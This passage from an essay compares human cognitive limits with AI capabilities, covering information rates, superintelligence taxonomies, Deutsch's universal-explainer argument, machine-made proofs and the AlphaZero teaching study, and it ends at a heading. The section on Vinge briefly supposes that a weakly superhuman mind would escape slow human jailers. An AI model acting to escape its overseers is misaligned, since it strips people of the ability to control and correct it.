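One might suspect the fingers of holding the typist back. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, having inspected it first. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so somebody who knows which one she is looking at has taken in 65 bits. In a record solution of 12.78 seconds, the solver spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection, which gives 11.8 bits a second for perception without much movement. Zheng and Meister's other rates include these:

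| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English; playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects shown for half a second | 30–50 |

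"About 10" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the highest entries are ten times the lowest. The results also depend on how the researcher counts. Listening comes to 13 bits a second and speaking to 39, although people normally listen at the speed someone else is talking. The gap probably reflects how each calculation allows for the predictability of language more than any difference between people's ability to listen and to speak.

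Separate lines of research produce similar figures. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that in 1952 the psychologist William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice and found that reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Since the logarithm gives the information in bits, people were gaining information at a constant rate. Paul Fitts measured a rate for movement by dividing the difficulty of hitting a target, in bits, by the time taken. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports about 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people pointing with a mouse. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable a display was and how long people saw it. From people's accuracy, they estimated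 that the processes that select what reaches conscious attention can handle 3 to 4 bits a second.

The expert typist is less than three times faster than average, so practice raises the rate by a small factor. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish analysis of 168,000 volunteers who typed 51 words a minute on average, or about 4 bits a second by the same calculation.

By contrast, suppose a language model takes in three books of 100,000 words each in ten seconds. At 1 bit per character, that is 150,000 bits a second. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, since the human figure includes only information that a person demonstrably uses, and a model may not use every word it takes in. But the model's rate is 15,000 times the human one, so it would still be far ahead if it wasted most of the text. In StarCraft tournaments against people, organisers have had to limit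 the machines to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He nevertheless found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints that can each be in one of 10 positions and are recorded 10 times a second. This overestimates the information because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. Counting keys while ignoring the predictability of English would likewise overestimate the information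 rate of Zheng and Meister's typist by several times. Sauerbrei's general point still holds after this correction, but it concerns balance and movement more than thinking.

Another objection is that people absorb a great deal without noticing. Each eye has 6 million cone cells, the receptors for colour and detail, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Some of that might shape the brain without reaching consciousness. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and if their brains adapted perfectly to this, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation is sound, but the example is unusually simple. A child who picks up the grammar and accent of her neighbours without trying has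 surely learned much more than 2 bits, and it is hard to say how fast.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a discussion of brain–computer interfaces, accepts the measurements but describes what they leave out. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube positions her fingers, steadies her grip and corrects the movement by touch, but the measurement includes only her choice of which face to turn. It also leaves out the shared knowledge that lets a short sentence convey a great deal. Jiang also points out that all the estimates come from people acting through their bodies in a fixed task, so a faster stream of plans or ideas might exist inside the head, although nobody has measured one.

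Zheng and Meister think the impression of a rich inner life is an illusion, which arises because a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second and so feels as if she were doing them all. Their evidence about thought without action is weaker than their evidence about typing. It comes from the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other identifies it with 20 yes/no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million items, or 20 bits, so a player who chooses an item in a few seconds produces 10 bits a second or less. But this measures only the information in the final choice, and the player may have considered much else before making it.

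The figure of 10 bits a second is a well-supported limit on deliberate action in tasks with a clear right answer, but it does not measure how good the thinking is. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits a second. The world champion and a beginner would score the same if they took equal time. A person with ten times the throughput might just make ordinary decisions more quickly.

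### What a person can learn in a lifetime

Griffiths's ceiling of a million hours on a lifetime's learning is generous, since someone who is awake for 16 hours a day until age 80 has about 470,000 waking hours.

Zheng and Meister infer how much a person could learn in a lifetime from the rate of 10 bits a second. If she lived for 100 years and memorised at that rate day and night, she would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's rate of nearly 18 bits a second, she would acquire about 7 gigabytes. The human genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if every part of it independently shaped the brain. Bostrom cites a much lower estimate of what an adult brain actually stores, a billion bits, which is an eighth of a gigabyte.

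The brain seems able to store far more than a person could learn. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or connections between neurons, and each can vary in strength enough to hold perhaps 5 bits. Zheng and Meister calculate a capacity of about 50 terabytes, roughly 10,000 times what they think a person could ever learn. They regard this as a vast overestimate, because many combinations of connections would not produce a working brain. But if the true capacity is even a hundredth of that, the speed of learning limits people's knowledge before storage does, so a larger long-term memory would be of little benefit.

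Practice helps here mainly by improving what a person studies. Griffiths observes that people choose the material they learn from, and a good teacher chooses even better material. Machines can instead be given more material. AlphaGo, for example, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated Go before it beat one of the best players in history.

### Communication between minds

People have to pass on what they know through speech, writing and gesture, so one mind can inform another only as fast as people speak, listen and read, which is between about 13 and 45 bits a second. Lawrence's figure of 2,000 bits a minute, or 33 a second, falls in the same range. At 13 bits a second, an expert who talked for eight hours a day would need about eighteen months to transmit 200 million bits, a small part of even the lower estimate of what she knows.

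Practice increases what each bit achieves more than it increases the number of bits. Colleagues who have worked together for years, for example, can leave a good deal unsaid. This helps only within the group, because outsiders may not understand its abbreviations.

Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that combine their databases every hour, so that each copy knows whatever any copy has learned. Current systems already do part of this. Genewein and colleagues note that identical AI systems can learn directly from one another's experience by averaging the numerical adjustments each makes to its network as it learns. Different systems cannot do this so easily because they need a common format. Bostrom therefore doubts that the first brains copied into software could exchange memories at all. Even with a complete recording of another system's decisions, a system may not be able to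 tell which actions caused which results, and may need to try them for itself.

### Fatigue, error and bias

These limits are real, but their sizes are known much less precisely. Bostrom says brains tire after a few hours of work and begin a permanent decline after a few decades. Those descriptions are reasonable, but the times vary greatly with the work and the person. People can build up stamina for an exam or a night shift, but they still have to sleep.

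Psychologists can measure how often people show a particular bias, but there is no sensible way to combine the results into one measure of human irrationality. Attention also produces errors, such as the attentional blink, in which a person who has just noticed one item tends to miss another that appears shortly afterwards. Checklists and written calculations help with some errors, usually by moving part of the work out of the head.

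A microprocessor does not get tired, and Sotala describes how a human mind copied into software might also avoid fatigue. Its owner could save a copy when it was rested and motivated, run the copy until it tired, and then start again from the saved version. Software that does not tire can still make mistakes. Language models, for example, invent facts and can repeat the prejudices in their training text.

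### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence. Most of the human limits above have a counterpart in that list, though fatigue and bias do not.

| Digital advantage | Human counterpart | How well anyone knows the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | about 10 bits/s, or 5 to 50 depending on the task | measured for tasks with a right answer |
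| Internal processing speed | neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | measured for neurons; unknown for thought |
| Working memory and memorisation | about four chunks; a few gigabytes in a lifetime | the chunks measured, the lifetime total inferred |
| Substrate independence | one brain, which nobody can replace | no quantity to measure |
| Lossless replication | a new adult takes two to three decades and knows none of what her parents learned | observed directly |
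| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | about 13 to 45 bits/s | measured, but sensitive to the method |

Substrate independence means that an AI system can move to another computer, perhaps a faster one, and might even do so while running. Developers can stop it for any length of time and restart it later. Lossless replication means that they can copy its accumulated experience as well as its program. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it, whereas raising a child to 18 costs between $216,000 and $252,000, according to a 2010 American estimate that Sotala quotes. The child may still need several years of training before doing skilled work.

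Of the six, copying is already routine and fast reading is in daily use, but a single AI system that spreads itself across many kinds of hardware while it works is still largely a prospect.

All six grow with computing power, so any fixed comparison quickly goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware has improved by a factor of 1.5, investment has grown by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10 and regard as conservative and very uncertain. The human figures hardly change in a year, although people benefit from faster computers.

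### Where people still do better

People learn from much less data than AI systems do. Someone who heard 150 words a minute through every waking hour of an 80-year life would hear about 4 billion words. GPT-3's training text was nearly a hundred times longer, at about 400 billion words. A child speaks fluently after only a few years of listening. Cohen and colleagues argue that people can often adapt to a new situation after one or two examples, and that infants use a kind of built-in framework for finding structure. They rely on earlier work in developmental psychology and do not report testing people and current AI systems on the same new task.

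The comparison with GPT-3 also needs care. Griffiths suggests that evolution shaped the human brain before birth, much as initial training shapes a machine. A language model starts without that inheritance. Once trained, it can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the user's request, as a person can. People have a clearer advantage in retaining what they learn and building on it for decades, whereas current models remain weak at continual learning.

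The brain also uses little power, about 20 watts by the usual textbook figure, or some 14 megawatt-hours over 80 years. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation, which uses continuously varying physical quantities, could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital computation. The brain's advantage is less certain for a single task, because a person might spend a day on a summary that a machine produces in seconds, and the machine's developers can spread the energy used in training over millions of users. A fair comparison requires deciding how much of the machine's training and the person's education to count.

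How much these advantages matter depends on what is scarce. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI performance was nearing a plateau as new data ran short. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training systems on data they generate through their own activity, as AlphaGo's developers did with simulated games. This works well for Go, where a program can play as many games as needed and the rules determine the winner, but less well where data from the world arrives slowly. Griffiths mentions particle physics, cosmology, and software that has to learn a new user's habits before the user gives up on it.

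## Whether removing limits changes a mind in degree or in kind

Most of the limits on human thinking can be measured, in units such as spikes per second, chunks, bits and years, and loosening them gives a mind more of something it already has. People disagree about whether enough of these increases could ever produce a different kind of mind. Here, two minds differ only in *degree* if the weaker one, given enough extra time and memory, could do and understand everything the stronger one can, and in *kind* if no amount would be enough. A superintelligence that differed from people only in degree could in principle explain anything it knew to a sufficiently patient person, while one that differed in kind might have some ideas that people could no more understand than a dog could understand algebra.

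### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains, according to *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to this part of the book, compares improving a mind to improving a baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

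Thinking faster and adding more minds help with different tasks. Someone who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner than one. More minds help most when the work can be divided into parts. For example, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. This was a collective achievement, but it falls well short of Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence because it was in a single domain.

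Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three forms to define. Bostrom compares it to the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. He also distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, the tasks it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, which also includes what it could do by first building a different system or becoming one. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. But a mind can build another without coming to understand what the other understands, just as parents who know no mathematics can raise a mathematician.

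Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, had earlier drawn a simpler distinction between a *weakly superhuman* mind, which is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, and a *strongly superhuman* mind, which is better in some further way that Vinge found hard to describe. He thought even a weakly superhuman mind could be dangerous, because a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did would surely find a way to escape. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, one week would feel to it like 19,000 years. He also thought that any mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which would take a day or two at that speed.

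Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, so time is not the only thing that holds a dog back. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence by speed alone. But it only shows that there is a level above dogs, not that there is another above people, who may already have whatever dogs lack.

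### Deutsch's argument for a difference of degree

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that there is no higher level. He argues for this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes at length, and in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any algorithm, because each step requires only reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol.
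2. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, and thinking is a physical process. Some algorithm could therefore reproduce whatever a superintelligence does when it thinks.
3. As pieces of hardware, then, a brain and a superintelligence differ only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory to themselves, using the same technology that the superintelligence uses.
5. People are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can come to understand anything that any mind could explain.
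6. With enough speed and memory, therefore, a person could understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

The first premise is uncontroversial. The second is Deutsch's principle about physics, which Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* treats as a powerful idea that might be false. Both premises concern what is possible in principle, and the practical gap is enormous. By the lowest estimate that Sotala collected, a mind needs 10¹¹ operations a second, so a person doing one operation every ten seconds by hand would need about 32,000 years to reproduce one second of its thought.

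Patel objected to the fourth premise because he doubted that anyone could expand a human brain easily and without limit. Difficulty alone doesn't refute a claim about what is possible in principle. But the premise does change whom the conclusion is about, since a person whose brain had gained that much speed and memory would be an enhanced human, and perhaps a superintelligence herself. Deutsch also ends up describing an enhanced human when he answers people who think some minds might have special hardware for, say, mathematical insight. He replies that such hardware could only be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of the brain and give the insight to a person who lacked it. That seems right, but this person would need a new part that did a particular job, in addition to more time and memory.

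The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Deutsch defends it against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If the obstacle is speed or memory, Deutsch says, computers can help. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the supernatural.

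This reply is incomplete, because another mind might be able to grasp an explanation that people cannot. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, for example, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch also needs to claim that people, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything that can be explained. History partly supports this claim, since people discovered quantum theory with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, without any obvious biological upgrade. Human understanding therefore reaches much further than our ancestors needed it to, but it might still have a limit.

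Patel also asked how all people could be universal explainers when more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, a level at which people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed this to culture and motivation, and compared such people to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but does not want it enough to learn. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some other trait the twins share. He had no evidence for this, and he does not seem to need it for his argument. Premise 3 allows for differences in speed and memory, so he could have accepted that people's brains differ and said that some people would take longer to understand quantum computing.

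### A proof with a billion steps

A person can carry out an algorithm without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His replies convince people outside that he is fluent, but he does not understand a word. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly says that, with unlimited time and an infinite notebook, he could probably compute a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function and still have no idea what the result meant.

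A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. If that is right, it doesn't help people who want to understand a superintelligence by simulating it with a pencil, because they would be in the man's position. Deutsch can answer that he never equated computing with understanding, which is why he makes universal explanation a separate premise. But then the facts about pencils and algorithms do little to support his conclusion, which depends almost entirely on the fifth premise.

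Suppose a computer produces a proof with a billion steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A mathematician who spends ten seconds on each step and works 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,400 years to check it. Thirty-five mathematicians with 40-year careers could do it in relay, each leaving notes for the next. A mind a million times faster could check the proof in under three hours.

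Even the verdict would not be certain. A checker who misjudged one step in a million would misjudge about a thousand of the proof's billion steps. If a second, equally good checker made her mistakes independently, the expected number of steps that both misjudged would be about 0.001. Reliability therefore matters here as well as speed, and a second check would greatly improve it.

If the fast mind does exactly what the relay did, one step at a time and with an ordinary memory, it reaches the same verdict sooner, but there is no reason to think it understands the proof any better. It has seen every step itself, but even working without a break, it finishes more than 300 subjective years after the first steps. By then it remembers little more about them than the last mathematician in the relay could find in the notes.

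Someone who understands a proof can usually explain its main idea, which assumptions matter, and how to adapt the method to a similar problem. Checking the steps does not give her this understanding. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that it is not enough to know that no obstacle blocks the route one took, because one must also know why one took it.

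After its three hours of checking, the fast mind could spend the rest of the year, equivalent to nearly a million years of human thought, looking for those reasons by finding repeated patterns, turning them into general results and shortening the proof. If it had the abilities of a good mathematician and the proof had some structure to find, it would probably end up understanding a lot. Vinge's dog could have the same million years and get nowhere, because speed can lead to understanding only in a mind that already knows how to use the time.

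A larger memory might help more directly. Some theorems may have no short proof, and a mind that could hold a billion steps at once might see the whole argument as a person sees a ten-line proof. If it could immediately say what would go wrong without a given assumption, it would understand the proof better than the relay did, by the same test we use for people. A difference in quantity would then have produced a large difference in understanding.

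### Machine-made proofs in 2025 and 2026

In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu (2025) asked what would count as understanding if an AI system produced a proof too long for anyone to follow in a lifetime. The best-known real case, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, is still well short of that, at 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. At a minute a line, one person could read the Lean version in about five working years, although a single line may contain many small steps.

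Gamburd, who wrote soon after the announcement in September 2026, noted that nobody had yet publicly claimed to have read even the 166 pages in full. He places proofs on a staircase according to how much of them a person has followed:

- In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. A computer checked nearly 2,000 cases, but people devised the strategy.
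- Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and by 2014 a computer had checked his proof formally. The strategy was again a human one that he could explain to other people.
- Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used machine assistance for a proof on a problem related to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.
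- For OpenAI's proof, a machine assembled the strategy, starting from earlier human work. People can presumably still read it.
- Above these would be proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

Gamburd expects proofs of the last kind before long, because developers reward AI systems when a proof checker accepts their work, whether or not people can read it. This is a reasonable prediction about systems trained that way, but it is not evidence that they have ideas people could never grasp, since the same training would also produce simple ideas badly explained.

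The early reactions to OpenAI's proof fit the second possibility at least as well. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans", but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. They were speaking two weeks after the paper's release, and mathematicians often need much longer to absorb a difficult proof by a human.

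In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured one way in which machine proofs differ from human ones. Mathematicians shorten their proofs with lemmas, which are results proved once and used many times. Comparing a proof with a version written out in full, without lemmas, shows how much of the available compression the proof achieves. Aryal found that formal proofs written by AI achieved 31 per cent of the available compression, compared with 73 per cent in mathlib, a large library of formal proofs written by people. Among proofs that did not use automated tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent, so automation accounts for only part of the gap.

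Compression matters for human readers because a good lemma packs a long argument into one item, like a chunk in working memory. But a very short proof can be hard to follow. Developers could also train systems to write more compressed proofs, and according to Aryal, some work on automated provers already uses measures of compression as targets.

Formal checking leaves other gaps. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that a formal system can verify syntax but not meaning. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that a proof checker cannot verify that somebody translated the original statement into formal language correctly. It also warns of "odorless" proofs, which look like good human ones and pass every check but give less insight than a reader would expect. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*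 (2026) grants the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's suggestion that some formal proofs might provide a different kind of understanding from the usual one, but denies that formal correctness is enough to make a proof valuable.

People can also work on a proof after they receive it. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, recommends rederiving manageable pieces of a long machine proof by familiar methods, perhaps with help from AI. The hope is that somebody will eventually find a simpler proof. This would work on a billion-step proof only if it breaks into pieces that make sense separately.

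Gamburd describes a harder test that the mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed for the machines. Sarnak would give a prover a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan, with no outside data or theory, and ask whether the conjecture is true. He predicts that the prover would fail, because the known proof depends on theories that mathematicians built up over a long time. If he is wrong, a machine would have settled the conjecture without the concepts people use, and people would know that important statements are true without knowing why. Current systems cannot test his prediction, because they learned from human mathematics.

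### Concepts too large to hold and questions closed to people

Some ideas may require holding more things in mind at once than any person can. Suppose ten switches control a light, which is on whenever an odd number of them are up. You can't predict the light from the positions of nine switches, because flipping the tenth always changes it. But the rule is easy to understand, since "an odd number" is a single chunk. The light might instead follow a table that randomly assigns on or off to each of the 1,024 possible settings. A person could look up any setting in the table, but there would be no underlying rule to understand.

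The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a rule has real structure, but even its shortest description has thirty parts, each affecting all the others. A person could write the rule down and study a few parts at a time. A mind that could hold all thirty might see at once how changing one would affect the rest, and use the rule as easily as people use the concept "odd".

People often get around this problem by inventing better concepts. Calculus once strained the best minds in Europe, and now teenagers learn it. But nobody has shown that every complicated structure can be divided into pieces small enough for a person to understand. A clear counterexample would be hard to find, because anyone who could describe it well would already have begun to break it down.

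The philosopher Colin McGinn makes the stronger claim that people are *cognitively closed* to whatever links consciousness to the brain, meaning that our ways of forming concepts could never lead us to grasp it. We can introspect our experiences and observe the neurons in a brain, but neither method shows us both, and we have no third method that would show us the link. He does not think the link is supernatural, and another kind of mind might find it simple. Deutsch's reply to Rees therefore does not address McGinn's position.

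The linguist Noam Chomsky separates *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. He argues that the structure that gives any biological system its strengths also limits it. The structure of a child's mind lets her learn a language quickly, but presumably makes other things hard or impossible for her. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at the prime-numbered junctions, however long it practises.

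These arguments make it plausible that people have limits of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular question is beyond people. People often fail at something for centuries and then succeed. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails because a rat cannot ask about prime numbers, whereas people can ask about consciousness. Understanding a question is some reason to hope for an answer, though it doesn't guarantee one. There might also be questions that people could not ask, and we would be unable to list them.

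Closure is relative to a type of mind, so enhancement might overcome it. A brain with additional parts might be able to form a concept that an ordinary human brain never could. McGinn would then be right about people as they are, and Deutsch about people as they might become. An enhanced person would differ in kind from an ordinary person, even if the two had started out alike.

### The "super-equipped" objection

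Some critics accept that machines may far outperform people but reject the word "superintelligence". They argue that the advantages usually listed, such as faster processing, more memory and direct sharing of knowledge, are better equipment for the same mental operations. A crane can lift much more than a person, but it is still lifting. These critics would call such a system *super-equipped* instead.

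This is a fair description of a speed superintelligence, but it is a weak objection to Bostrom's definition, which is about performance and does not require new mental operations. Two systems can also share the same basic operations without being equally good at thinking. The better algorithms in Sotala's production-planning example, for instance, just arranged ordinary computer operations in a better way. To rule out quality superintelligence, the critics would need a list of the ways a mind can think and a reason to believe the list is complete. Their failure to imagine other ways would not be enough, because they would also fail if other ways existed but human minds could not conceive of them.

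On a stronger version of the objection, a result that could never be explained to a person would not be intelligent at all. Any expert can teach a motivated learner, given enough time, so a proof that no mathematician could follow would just be a failure to communicate. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) takes a similar view, calling a proof a message between people and arguing that a machine-verified but unreadable proof conveys only a single bit, whether the checker accepted it.

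That does not work as a test of intelligence, though it may be true of what mathematicians want from a proof. A chess program that beats the world champion with moves nobody can explain has still won. A one-bit answer can also be very useful, for example to an engineer who needs to know whether a control system can ever enter a dangerous state. And if only explicable achievements counted as intelligent, the test would disqualify a human player who finds brilliant moves by intuition. The phrase "given enough time" is also vague. The billion-step proof passes the test if 1,400 years is enough, but fails if the learner has only one lifetime.

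### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In chess, researchers have tested whether people can learn new ideas from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

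When AlphaZero processes a position, its neural network produces thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search. They calculated the simplest direction on which the preferred line scored higher at every move. For instance, the direction might correspond to how active the pieces are. The method can also find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

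This produced many candidate concepts, which they filtered in two stages. First they tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, could learn it. They trained this version on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games described those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did, or better. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both stages.

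Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. He first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
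| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth player's second score, but the gain printed beside it fits 16, as does the 44 per cent in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.)

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, but that figure looks too small, because those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement. Counting only the rises and falls gives weaker evidence, because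 a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear what the players learned. The puzzles before and after were different, so some of the gain could come from the later puzzles being easier. The players may also have realised that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that such strong players already look for unusual ideas. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, a comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The grandmasters had no such comparison, and a second group who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

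In one position, a grandmaster put his bishop on the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, and only then retreated it to the square he had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the enemy king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why it worked. He solved none of four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

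Another concept involved valuing space on the board above extra pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before training but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The preprint suggests that people and AlphaZero share ideas such as space and king safety but prioritize them differently. This would be a difference of degree, which more examples could perhaps reduce.

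The study can show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much is beyond them, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a weaker player could learn. The concepts they discarded were not necessarily beyond people, since many were probably already familiar or useful in only one position. Chess also makes this learning easier, because players share a vocabulary developed over centuries and are used to learning from examples. Schut and colleagues expect that in other fields people may need new language before they can learn concepts from a machine.

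## Enhanced human intelligence and how far it has got

The four grandmasters got better at AlphaZero's puzzles by studying them, which hardly anyone would call human enhancement. The term usually means using technology, such as drugs, genetic changes or implants, to make someone more capable than people normally are. Enhancement might let an actual person think like a human without the usual limits, but nobody has got very far yet. Stimulants produce small gains at best, the larger gains from genetics are predictions, and implants mainly restore abilities that patients have lost.

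### What counts as an enhancement

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) defines an enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what is normal or gives her a capability that normal, unenhanced people do not have. An implant that let her repeat thirty random digits after one hearing would improve a normal ability, while one that let her sense magnetic north would give her a new one. A treatment that only restores or preserves health is therapy but not enhancement. Some treatments are both, such as COVID-19 vaccination, which protects a person's health by giving her an immunity that people do not normally have.

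Under a strict definition, a treatment enhances someone only if it takes her beyond the normal range. A pill that raised an average person's memory to a level that a third of people have without it would not qualify, even though she could do more than before. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of methods for improving cognition, uses a looser definition, which covers anything that aims to improve mental functioning beyond what good health requires. The pill qualifies under that definition, but so do physical exercise and sleep. Researchers who test drugs on healthy people seem to use the looser definition, since they look for any improvement over a placebo and do not ask whether it takes anyone past the normal range.

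Erler and Müller also separate enhancements from tools. An enhancement changes how a person's own body or mind works, whereas a calculator multiplies long numbers for its user without making her any better at arithmetic. Many uses of AI are like the calculator, so Erler and Müller introduce a wider term, *intellectual augmentation*, for technological improvements in a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not her own faculties change. This includes every cognitive enhancement, as well as tools such as calculators that are not enhancements. The improvement can also be indirect. A headset that stimulates the brain to sharpen concentration would augment the wearer's attention, and so would one that beeps when her mind wanders.

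This distinction matters for superintelligence because a person with a good enough AI system on her phone could answer almost any question. She might then be superintelligent without any change to her brain, but only if the phone counts as part of her mind rather than as a tool.

### Otto's notebook

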